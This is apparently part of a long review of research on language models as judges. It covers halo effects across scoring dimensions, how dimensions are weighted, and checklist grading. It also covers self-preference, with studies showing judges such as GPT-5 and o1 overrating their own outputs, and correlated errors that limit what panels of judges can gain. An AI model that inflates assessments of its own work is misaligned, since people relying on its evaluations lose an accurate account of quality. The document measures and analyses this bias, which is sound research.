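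If the scores influence each other because the judge produces them together, separate prompts should reduce that influence. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 ENEM essays with six of the cheaper models. Scoring each competency in its own call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The drop doesn't prove that the separate scores were more accurate, because each call adds its own random variation, which also makes the scores less correlated.

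Li and Chaturvedi found no consistent benefit from separate prompts when they measured average CorrGap over four tasks. They also tried telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions, and tested a method of their own called DimCheck:

| Judge | One joint prompt | Separate prompts | Separate, told to ignore other dimensions | Separate, with DimCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.164 |
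| Gemma 3 27B | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.205 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.139 |

Separate prompts clearly helped only Qwen3 32B. The two studies' results may differ because Sunkavalli's judges returned only a short list of numbers, while the joint prompt here asked for an analysis before each score and told the judge to treat the dimensions independently. Those instructions may already have prevented some of the leakage between dimensions.

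DimCheck edits the judge's explanation. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was scoring a summary's relevance but wrote that it "lacks a clear narrative flow", which concerns coherence. DimCheck has a model go through the other dimensions one at a time and delete any evidence that concerns only them. The judge then gives a new score based on the text and the edited explanation.

This reduced CorrGap by 10% to 15% compared with ordinary separate prompts, with little change in accuracy. DimCheck edited between 56% and 84% of the explanations, but only 8% to 10% of the scores changed. The judge still sees the whole text when it scores again, so irrelevant qualities can still influence the score. On SummEval, the editing took Llama 3.3 70B about 120 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the original scoring. A smaller model trained for the task did the editing in 20 minutes with nearly the same results.

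### What an overall score can predict

Researchers usually test a dimension score by comparing it with human scores on the same dimension. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) shows why a close match can mean very little. It uses 140 English essays, nearly all by language learners, with human scores for overall quality and ten dimensions. The reference scores come from the 12 most consistent of 80 raters.

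Three models scored each dimension in a separate prompt. In another prompt, they gave only an overall score. The table shows how well both kinds of score matched the human ranking on three dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match. The first number in each cell is for the dimension's own prompt and the second is for the overall prompt:

| Judge | Complexity of language | Logic | Willingness to communicate |
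|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted complexity, logic and willingness to communicate better than its separate scores for each dimension did. Llama's separate scores did better than its overall score on complexity and logic but worse on willingness to communicate.

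An overall score can do this well because the human scores barely distinguished the dimensions. The reference scores for overall quality correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those for each of the three dimensions. These correlations may partly reflect real links between writing skills, but the raters also gave their overall score first, which could have produced a halo effect in the scores that the study treats as correct.

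Bannò and colleagues therefore added a test that a model can't pass by judging only general writing ability. They put the ten dimensions on a common scale, then compared each essay's score on each dimension with its average across all ten. An unusually low score counted as a relative weakness and an unusually high one as a relative strength. A single overall score can't show either.

Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for its ability to find these strengths and weaknesses, with false alarms counting more than misses. A model that flagged everything would score about 12. On average, the models scored 28 to 34 for weaknesses and 32 to 36 for strengths, while a single human rater scored 31 and 35. The separate prompts therefore provided about as much information about individual dimensions as one human rater's scores did. Two human raters combined scored higher on average than every model.

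The results varied widely by dimension. All three models were much better than a single rater at spotting unusually complex language (65 to 74, compared with 42), but GPT-4.1 scored only 16 for spotting a lack of willingness to communicate. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the cut-off that gave the best result for each dimension.

### Some dimensions are harder to judge

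Cao and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's ratings of its own comments against those of two human coders. They report an F1 score for each dimension, which combines two measures. For a yes/no dimension, precision is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of all true "yes" cases that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge with a precision of 0.9 but a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of only 0.64. Some of the dimensions in the study had three levels instead of two, and for these F1 is an average over the levels. The results included:

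| What the judge assessed | F1 |
|---|---|
| Does the comment invite dialogue? | 0.99 |
| Does it suggest something to do next? | 0.98 |
| Does it mention a strength? | 0.97 |
| Does it criticise the answer? | 0.86 |
| Does it encourage positive feelings? | 0.79 |
| Can the student use it? | 0.75 |
| Does it promote independence? | 0.73 |

A judge can usually find an invitation or a named strength in the text of a comment, but it has to predict the comment's effect on a student to say whether the comment is usable or promotes independence.

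High scores don't always show much skill, though. The human coders found that about 95% of the comments suggested a next step, so a judge that always said "yes" would have been about 95% accurate, compared with GPT-4o's 98%. GPT-4o's 97% accuracy on strengths is more impressive, because only 67% of the comments mentioned a strength. GPT-4o was grading its own work here, but F1 doesn't show whether its mistakes made that work look better or worse.

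### A model and three people grade the same feedback

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, measured the direction of the errors. OpenAI o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 90 student answers explaining what short pieces of code do. Three researchers then scored all 360 pieces of feedback from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, without knowing who had written them. o1 also scored them with the same rubric.

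The table gives the average agreement between pairs of human raters and between o1 and each human. The measure is a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily:

| Criterion | Human and human | o1 and human |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what the student got right | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Identifies a flaw | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Guides the student towards improvement | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Doesn't give the answer away | 0.71 | 0.57 |
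| Uses a conversational tone | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Total score | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The low figures for tone are misleading. The raters gave identical scores more than 90% of the time, but nearly all the feedback scored 2, so they would often have agreed by chance. On the other criteria, o1 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Practice may explain some of this gap, since the researchers had discussed their disagreements over three trial rounds, while o1 received only the written rubric.

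Splitting the judgement into five criteria didn't remove self-preference. Compared with the human raters, o1 gave its own feedback higher total scores and the teaching assistants' feedback lower ones. It overrated its own feedback for acknowledging correct points, identifying flaws and not giving the answer away, and underrated the assistants' feedback for acknowledging correct points and guiding the student. Unlike a single total, the separate scores show where o1 and the humans disagreed, though not why.

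### Choosing and weighting the dimensions

Even a judge that scores every dimension correctly can produce a poor overall score if the dimensions don't matter for the purpose. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, using chats from a Chinese matchmaking platform where sales agents talk to parents seeking partners for their adult children. They had Claude Opus 4.6 score 60 chats by human agents on seven dimensions, then compared the scores with whether each parent bought the service (25 did).

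| Dimension | Correlation with a purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (knowing when to advance or pause) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.02 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. The platform's original weighted total correlated with purchases at 0.27, lower than either of those dimensions alone, although the researchers didn't test this difference for significance. Raising the weight on pacing from 20% to 40% and dropping memory, along with smaller changes, increased the correlation to 0.35.

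The new weights came from a pilot study of only 14 chats, so testing them on 60 different ones was a useful check. The researchers then repeatedly chose weights using three quarters of the 60 chats and tested them on the rest. The average correlation was 0.29, against 0.18 for equal weights, but the results varied widely because each test used only 15 chats.

Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that memory was irrelevant to sales. But Claude may have scored memory badly, and they can't rule this out because they didn't compare its scores with human ones. Claude also read the parents' replies, and an eager buyer could make an agent's pacing look good. A sale isn't necessarily a good outcome either. In a separate set of successful chats from the same platform, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund.

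Without outcome data, developers have to rely on judgement. Chen, Haldar and colleagues suggest giving guidance the most weight in feedback on code, and perhaps dropping tone, since almost every output scored 2 on it. A dimension can't help rank outputs if they all get the same score on it.

A weighted sum also lets high scores offset a failure that should be decisive. In the same study, feedback that scored at least 8 out of 10 was generally acceptable, but a 0 on any criterion made it unacceptable. Feedback that gives away the full answer but is otherwise perfect would score 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 8, so it would pass on the total alone, even though it leaves the student nothing to work out.

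The remedy is to set a minimum score for the dimensions that matter most, separately from the total. The matchmaking platform did this when it tested new instructions for its AI agent. One version had the higher quality score, 2.99 against 2.91, but the developers rejected it because it failed a safety test on recognising customers' polite refusals.

Weights can't correct a score that a halo effect has already distorted. Suppose the developer of the summary judge makes accuracy count for 80% of the total. The fluent but inaccurate summary now deserves 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, but a judge that scores it 5 for fluency and 4 for accuracy gives it a total of 4.2. With equal weights the total was one point too high, and now it is 1.6 points too high because the distorted score counts for more.

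### Telling new information from repetition

Separate scores are most likely to add information when the judge has to look at different evidence for each score. FactScore, for example, checks a summary's claims against the article one by one. If the judge only reads the text as a whole, it can base every score on the same impression, even when each dimension has its own prompt.

Whether separate scores are better also depends on their purpose. For ranking the learner essays, GPT-4.1's overall score worked better than its separate scores on the three dimensions above. But a teacher who wants to tell a student what to work on needs separate scores, and has to check that they reflect differences between dimensions within an essay as well as differences between students.

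A developer can test whether a judge scores dimensions separately by using a few outputs chosen to be strong on one dimension and weak on another, such as a fluent summary with several wrong facts and a clumsy one with every fact right. The judge should score the first higher on fluency and the second higher on accuracy. If it scores the fluent summary higher on both, its accuracy score is probably based on how well the summary reads.

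## Do yes/no criteria remove the bias?

Checklist grading splits a judgement more finely than dimension scores do, and there are good reasons to expect it to reduce self-preference too. The judge sees one answer at a time, so it can't choose its own over another model's. It marks each criterion yes or no instead of choosing between a 7 and an 8, which leaves less room to favour its own work. And its verdict on a narrow question, such as whether a text contains any commas, shouldn't depend on who wrote the text.

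Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models from 2025, which all served as both generators and judges. They came from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B. The researchers used three benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Each instruction is a criterion.
- LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The study used 177 of them, with 5,685 tests. Each test is a criterion, and the judge has to say whether the code would pass it.
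- HealthBench, the medical benchmark, has criteria that often call for judgement, such as whether an answer communicates well.

### A ratio of two false-pass rates

A judge that passes many of its own failures may simply be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare two false-pass rates:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

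The ratio is the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly passes in its own outputs, divided by the share it wrongly passes in the outputs of unrelated models, which excludes models from its own family. If those shares are 10% and 4%, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

The ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. A ratio of 20 could come from rates of 2% and 0.1% or from rates of 80% and 4%. According to the study's abstract, judges can be over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output is their own. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), misreports this relative increase as an error rate, with judges passing wrong answers "at rates up to 50%".

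The absolute rates on LiveCodeBench give a clearer picture:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
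| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was by far the largest. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed just as large a share of its own failures, but it also missed more than a fifth of the failures in unrelated models' code, while GPT-5 caught nearly all of them. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was much smaller than GPT-oss-120B's, even though its two rates were further apart (20 points versus 17).

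The effect on a final score also depends on how often a model fails. GPT-5's code failed only 337 tests, about 6% of the total, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of them when judging its own code. Those errors would raise its pass rate by about 2.2 points, while its errors in judging unrelated models would raise their pass rates by an average of 0.4 points. A 20-fold difference in false-pass rates therefore gave GPT-5 an advantage of only about 2 points. If all the models had failed half the tests, the same false-pass rates would have given it an advantage of 18 points.

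### Objective criteria can still be hard to check

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30) were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failed criteria, 7 of which it wrongly marked as passed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

A poor judge can still have a low ratio on IFEval. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Eight of the 12 judges passed at least 70% of their own failures. Language models often miscount words or commas, which a program can count without error.

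### How self-preference changes HealthBench scores

On HealthBench, six judges had a ratio significantly above 1 and four had a ratio significantly below 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, because it wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures. The four below 1 included Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.80.

To see how this affects scores, Pombal and colleagues subtracted a reference score from the score each judge gave each model. They then subtracted the judge's average difference over all 12 models, to allow for its general leniency. On this measure, GPT-5 favoured itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9.

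GPT-5 was 8 points ahead of every other model in the reference scores, so its bonus didn't decide first place, though it could decide a closer contest. Gemma 3 4B's judgements would change the ranking much more. Adding its deviations to the reference scores would lift it from tenth place to about level with GPT-5, which would fall from first to fourth.

Only part of the 10.9 points is self-preference. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. A lenient judge will tend to overrate any weak model, because a weak model has more failures for it to overlook. Subtracting the judge's average leniency doesn't correct for this. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on general ones, so no single adjustment could make their scores comparable.

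GPT-5's smaller bonus is better evidence of self-preference, because nine of the other 11 judges underrated GPT-5. The ratio and the score don't always match, because the score also reflects criteria that a judge wrongly marks as failed. When GPT-oss-120B failed a criterion, GPT-5 wrongly marked it as passed 1.37 times as often as it did for unrelated models, but the score it gave GPT-oss-120B was still 1.5 points too low on the same measure.

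### Models also decided what counted as a failure

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, one from each family. All five were also judges in the study. If GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed its own answer and two of the others agreed, the reference would count that pass as correct.

Pombal and colleagues checked this by leaving each judge's family out of the vote. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the other judges' ratios barely changed. The original reference had therefore hidden some of the bias. But the new reference is still a vote of models, so any mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

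Doctors' labels would be a better reference, but they cover only 34 general criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the labelled cases have exactly two graders, so when the two disagree there is no majority. The doctors don't agree especially well either. In *MeditronFO*, doctors score an F1 of 0.67 against each other's labels, and Gemma 4 31B scores 0.70 against the doctors' labels.

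### Negative criteria and sensitive topics

For a negative criterion such as "recommends more than the safe daily dose", the judge should return true for the 6 g paracetamol answer, even though true usually means that an answer did well. The prompt includes examples to prevent confusion. On these criteria, a judge favours itself by wrongly returning false for its own answer. Negative criteria are common. They made up 30% of the HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews.

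Pombal and colleagues used a statistical model to find which criteria increase self-preference, allowing for each judge's leniency and the difficulty of each conversation. Having written the output raised a judge's odds of an overly generous verdict 8% more on negative criteria than on positive ones. The topic mattered more. The effect of authorship on the odds was about twice as large for emergency referrals and global health as for criteria with no topic label. For communication it was 6.5 times as large, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 38.

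The study also sorted criteria by the aspect of quality they test, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality. Self-preference didn't clearly differ between these aspects, so rewriting a checklist to focus on accuracy wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

### Checklists against other formats

Nine of the judges also graded the IFEval answers by pairwise comparison and direct scoring. Pairwise comparison produced clearly the most self-preference, while direct scoring and yes/no criteria produced about the same amount. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it appears next to another model's.

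The direct scoring in this test was unusual because the judge received the full list of criteria and returned the fraction that the answer met, such as "2/3". That is close to a checklist with only the total recorded, so the result may not apply to a plain score from 1 to 10. Showing judges one criterion at a time didn't help either, since they favoured their own output slightly more than when they saw the whole list.

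Checklists did limit the effect of the bias when Pombal and colleagues used the totals to compare answers in pairs. When a judge overrated its own losing answer, the result was a tie rather than a win in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge.

Changing the scoring format can affect judges differently. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of scoring clinical advice. Switching from one to the other widened the gap between GLM-5's ratings of its own outputs and its ratings of other models' outputs from 3.6 to 6.4 points, but narrowed the same gap for Nemotron from 1.8 to 0.5 points.

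More reasoning didn't remove the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort was set to low, medium or high instead of the default, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The model may have become more lenient with itself, but the ratio would also rise if it improved more at catching other models' failures than at catching its own.

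### Are a strong model's mistakes harder to judge?

GPT-5's code rarely fails, and when it does, the bug may be subtle. A judge could then miss more of GPT-5's failures than a weak model's without favouring anyone. To test this, Pombal and colleagues measured how accurately all 12 judges had graded each answer, on average. They grouped answers with similar results and calculated the ratio again within each group. These are the LiveCodeBench ratios, with the hardest of the four groups on the left:

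| Judge | All answers | 50–60% accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed well above 1 in three groups. In the easiest group, it caught all of its own roughly 70 failures. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratios in the two hardest groups are no longer statistically significant. Small groups can also produce extreme ratios. Among the very easiest answers, not shown here, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 92.53 (interval 30 to 6,939) because judges passed almost none of the other models' failures.

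This control is imperfect because it measures difficulty by the judges' own errors. The average includes the verdict of the judge under test, and it counts correct code that judges failed as well as bad code that they passed. It also weights weak and strong judges equally. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma 3 4B was right only 46% of the time and GPT-5 97% of the time, so an answer that is hard for the average judge may be easy for GPT-5. An answer may also be hard for GPT-5 but easy for the other judges, for example if GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the code and misreads it again when it judges.

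Matching wrong answers item by item, as Roytburg and colleagues did, deals better with that last case. The judge faces the same question both times, so misunderstanding it can affect the verdict on either answer. But the other model's wrong answer may be less convincing than the judge's own, and grouping by difficulty is meant to control for this.

Pombal and colleagues also ran a check closer to item-by-item matching, comparing GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time on only the tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each comparison included between 209 and 247 shared failures. On HealthBench, the same check gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5.

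This is the study's best evidence that GPT-5 favours its own work, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. One might have a subtle logic error, while the other crashes. A stricter comparison would use only programs that return the same wrong result, much as Roytburg and colleagues compared answers that reached the same wrong conclusion.

### A committee of five families

Pombal and colleagues then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five, one from each family. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench. The last column is the committee's false-pass rate on a member's code, divided by its average rate on code from models unrelated to that member:

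| Member | Tests its code passed | Ratio when judging alone | Committee's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |

The committee significantly reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen3 235B, but GPT-5 still had a large advantage. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant.

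GPT-5's own vote can't fully account for the 4.18 that remained. A majority needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families had to pass each of these failures. The committee was also generally more lenient with stronger generators, as would happen if their mistakes were harder to spot. Part of GPT-5's original ratio of 20.15 therefore probably reflects how hard its mistakes are to spot. Dividing that ratio by 4.18 gives about 5, a rough estimate of the part specific to GPT-5 as a judge, which is close to the lowest result from the shared failures.

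The study's analysis doesn't support its claim that the improvement comes mainly from including accurate judges. The analysis predicts the average of the judges' individual ratios, not the ratio of their combined vote, and it finds that more accurate judges have higher ratios. In the same study, removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval, so disagreement could help developers find criteria that need rewriting.

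### Length, familiarity and recognition

Self-preference was stronger for long outputs on two of the three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio for all judges was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues note that longer outputs may be harder to evaluate, so this could be another effect of difficulty.

They tested predictability and self-recognition on the nine judges with downloadable weights. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 0.94 on IFEval.

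The ratio was more clearly linked to recognition. On LiveCodeBench, it was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and could be due to chance on IFEval. As with the earlier studies of recognition, this doesn't show which causes which. GPT-5, which had the largest ratio, wasn't among the nine judges, so neither test can explain its result.

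### Criteria that contain the answer

An objective criterion can still be hard to apply. To decide whether code passes a test, the judge has to work out what the code would do. Comparing an exam answer with an official one is usually easier, and self-preference may be weaker in such cases. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade both models' answers. Most of the marking guides included an official answer, and Lin found no sign that either judge favoured its own model family.

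For 12 of the questions, Lin also tested which part of the marking guide mattered. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change how well the judges agreed (0.88 with the criteria and 0.89 without, where 1 is perfect agreement). Removing the official answer as well cut agreement to 0.63 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. With so few questions, only two model families and no human graders, the study could easily have missed a small bias.

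## How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Pombal and colleagues' committee of five judges reduced GPT-5's advantage but didn't remove it, because sometimes most of the judges passed the same faulty code. Such a committee is an ensemble, which combines several judgements into one. An ensemble of different models is called a panel. A majority vote can correct one judge's mistake only if most of the others don't make it too.

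### The jury theorem

The usual argument for panels is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out its conditions:

- There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
- An odd number of voters each pick one option, and the majority wins.
- All the voters are equally likely to be right.
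- They are right more than half the time.
- They vote independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Under these conditions, accuracy rises with each increase in the size of the group and approaches 100%.

Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is about 90%. The effect reverses if the judges are worse than chance. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

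Adding judges can make a panel less accurate when some judges are better than others. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first judge alone.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and keeping the judges from communicating isn't enough. Suppose that 70 of 100 questions are easy and the other 30 contain a trap that catches every judge. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and so is a panel of any size, because the judges all fail on the same questions. Among the 30 trap questions alone, the judges' errors are independent, since every judge always fails and knowing that one failed doesn't help predict whether another will. But the judges are far worse than chance on those questions, so the theorem gives no reason to add more judges. Dietrich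 and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence conflict, and this example shows one way that can happen.

### Counting effective votes

To measure how far two judges share errors, researchers mark each judge's verdict on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate the correlation r between the two lists. A correlation of 0 is what independent errors would produce, and 1 means that the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. If the judges' error rates are e₁ and e₂, then:

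share of items on which both are wrong = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent. If their errors were correlated at r = 0.391, they would both be wrong on 17.2%.

The effective number of votes turns the average correlation into a number of judges. The idea comes from survey statistics. If k judges give scores with independent errors of variance v, the error of their average has variance v/k. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k instead. Setting this equal to v/n gives the number n of independent judges whose average would be just as precise:

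effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6, and never exceeds it:

| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 5.0 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
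| 0.771 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.3 |

The ceiling holds only if each new judge shares as many errors with the panel as the existing judges share with each other. A judge that makes its errors on different items would raise the ceiling.

The correlation in the last row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The events themselves may explain some of the models' high correlation, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong.

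The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) shows that three judges who are each right with probability p have a majority accuracy of 3p² − 2p³ if their errors are independent, and only p if their errors are identical. For cases between these two, Zhang assumes that the judges' shared chance of being right varies from item to item. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.391, this model gives 72.2% for three judges, and extending it to nine gives 73.7%. Adding eight judges to the first would therefore raise accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, compared with 20 if their errors were independent.

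Zhang's own data are close to the extreme case. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily advice on large US stocks. When all three advised on the same stock, they unanimously said "buy" more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a more typical panel: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" implies "A woman is playing an instrument", but neither implies nor contradicts "The woman is a professional".

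Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, have this form. The third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Every item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, in equal shares from those where people disagreed little, moderately and a lot. The panel also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task of picking the better of two answers is closer to how developers use judges.

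| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Predicted panel accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

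For the predictions in the last column, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, then simulated panels whose members made those mistakes independently. To allow for some items being hard for all the judges, the simulation handled items with low, medium and high human disagreement separately. On MNLI, this adjustment explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the real and simulated panels. But human disagreement is a rough guide to what is hard for models, and an item that misleads most models is treated as easy in the simulation if people find it obvious. A real panel might therefore not match the simulated independent panel even with more varied members.

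Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness barely changed the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94, and panel accuracy fell to 69.2%. A panel of five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, so adding more judges contributed little further information.

Mixing model families did little to make the judges' errors more independent. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes.

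Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because their most common label defines the right answer, so they can never all be wrong about an item, whereas the models can.

### Can better weighting recover the lost votes?

A simple majority gives every judge one vote, even if some are much better than others. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each judge's reliability without any reference labels. In its usual form, it works as follows:

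1. Treat the majority verdict on each item as the provisional answer.
2. For each judge, estimate how often it gives each verdict when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, so that judges who seem more reliable count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Such methods usually assume that judges' errors are independent once the correct answer is known. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) explains that this assumption is false when models share errors. If six of nine judges make the same mistake, the first step records their answer as correct, and the second step penalises the three judges who were right.

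In Kohli's test, Dawid-Skene weighting lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and barely changed it on SNLI and RewardBench. On AlphaNLI, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 11% of the gap to the independent panel. This was the best result from the two methods Kohli considers stable. The other, which used reference labels to weight each judge by its accuracy, gained at most 0.2 points. A third method, which set the weights from the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

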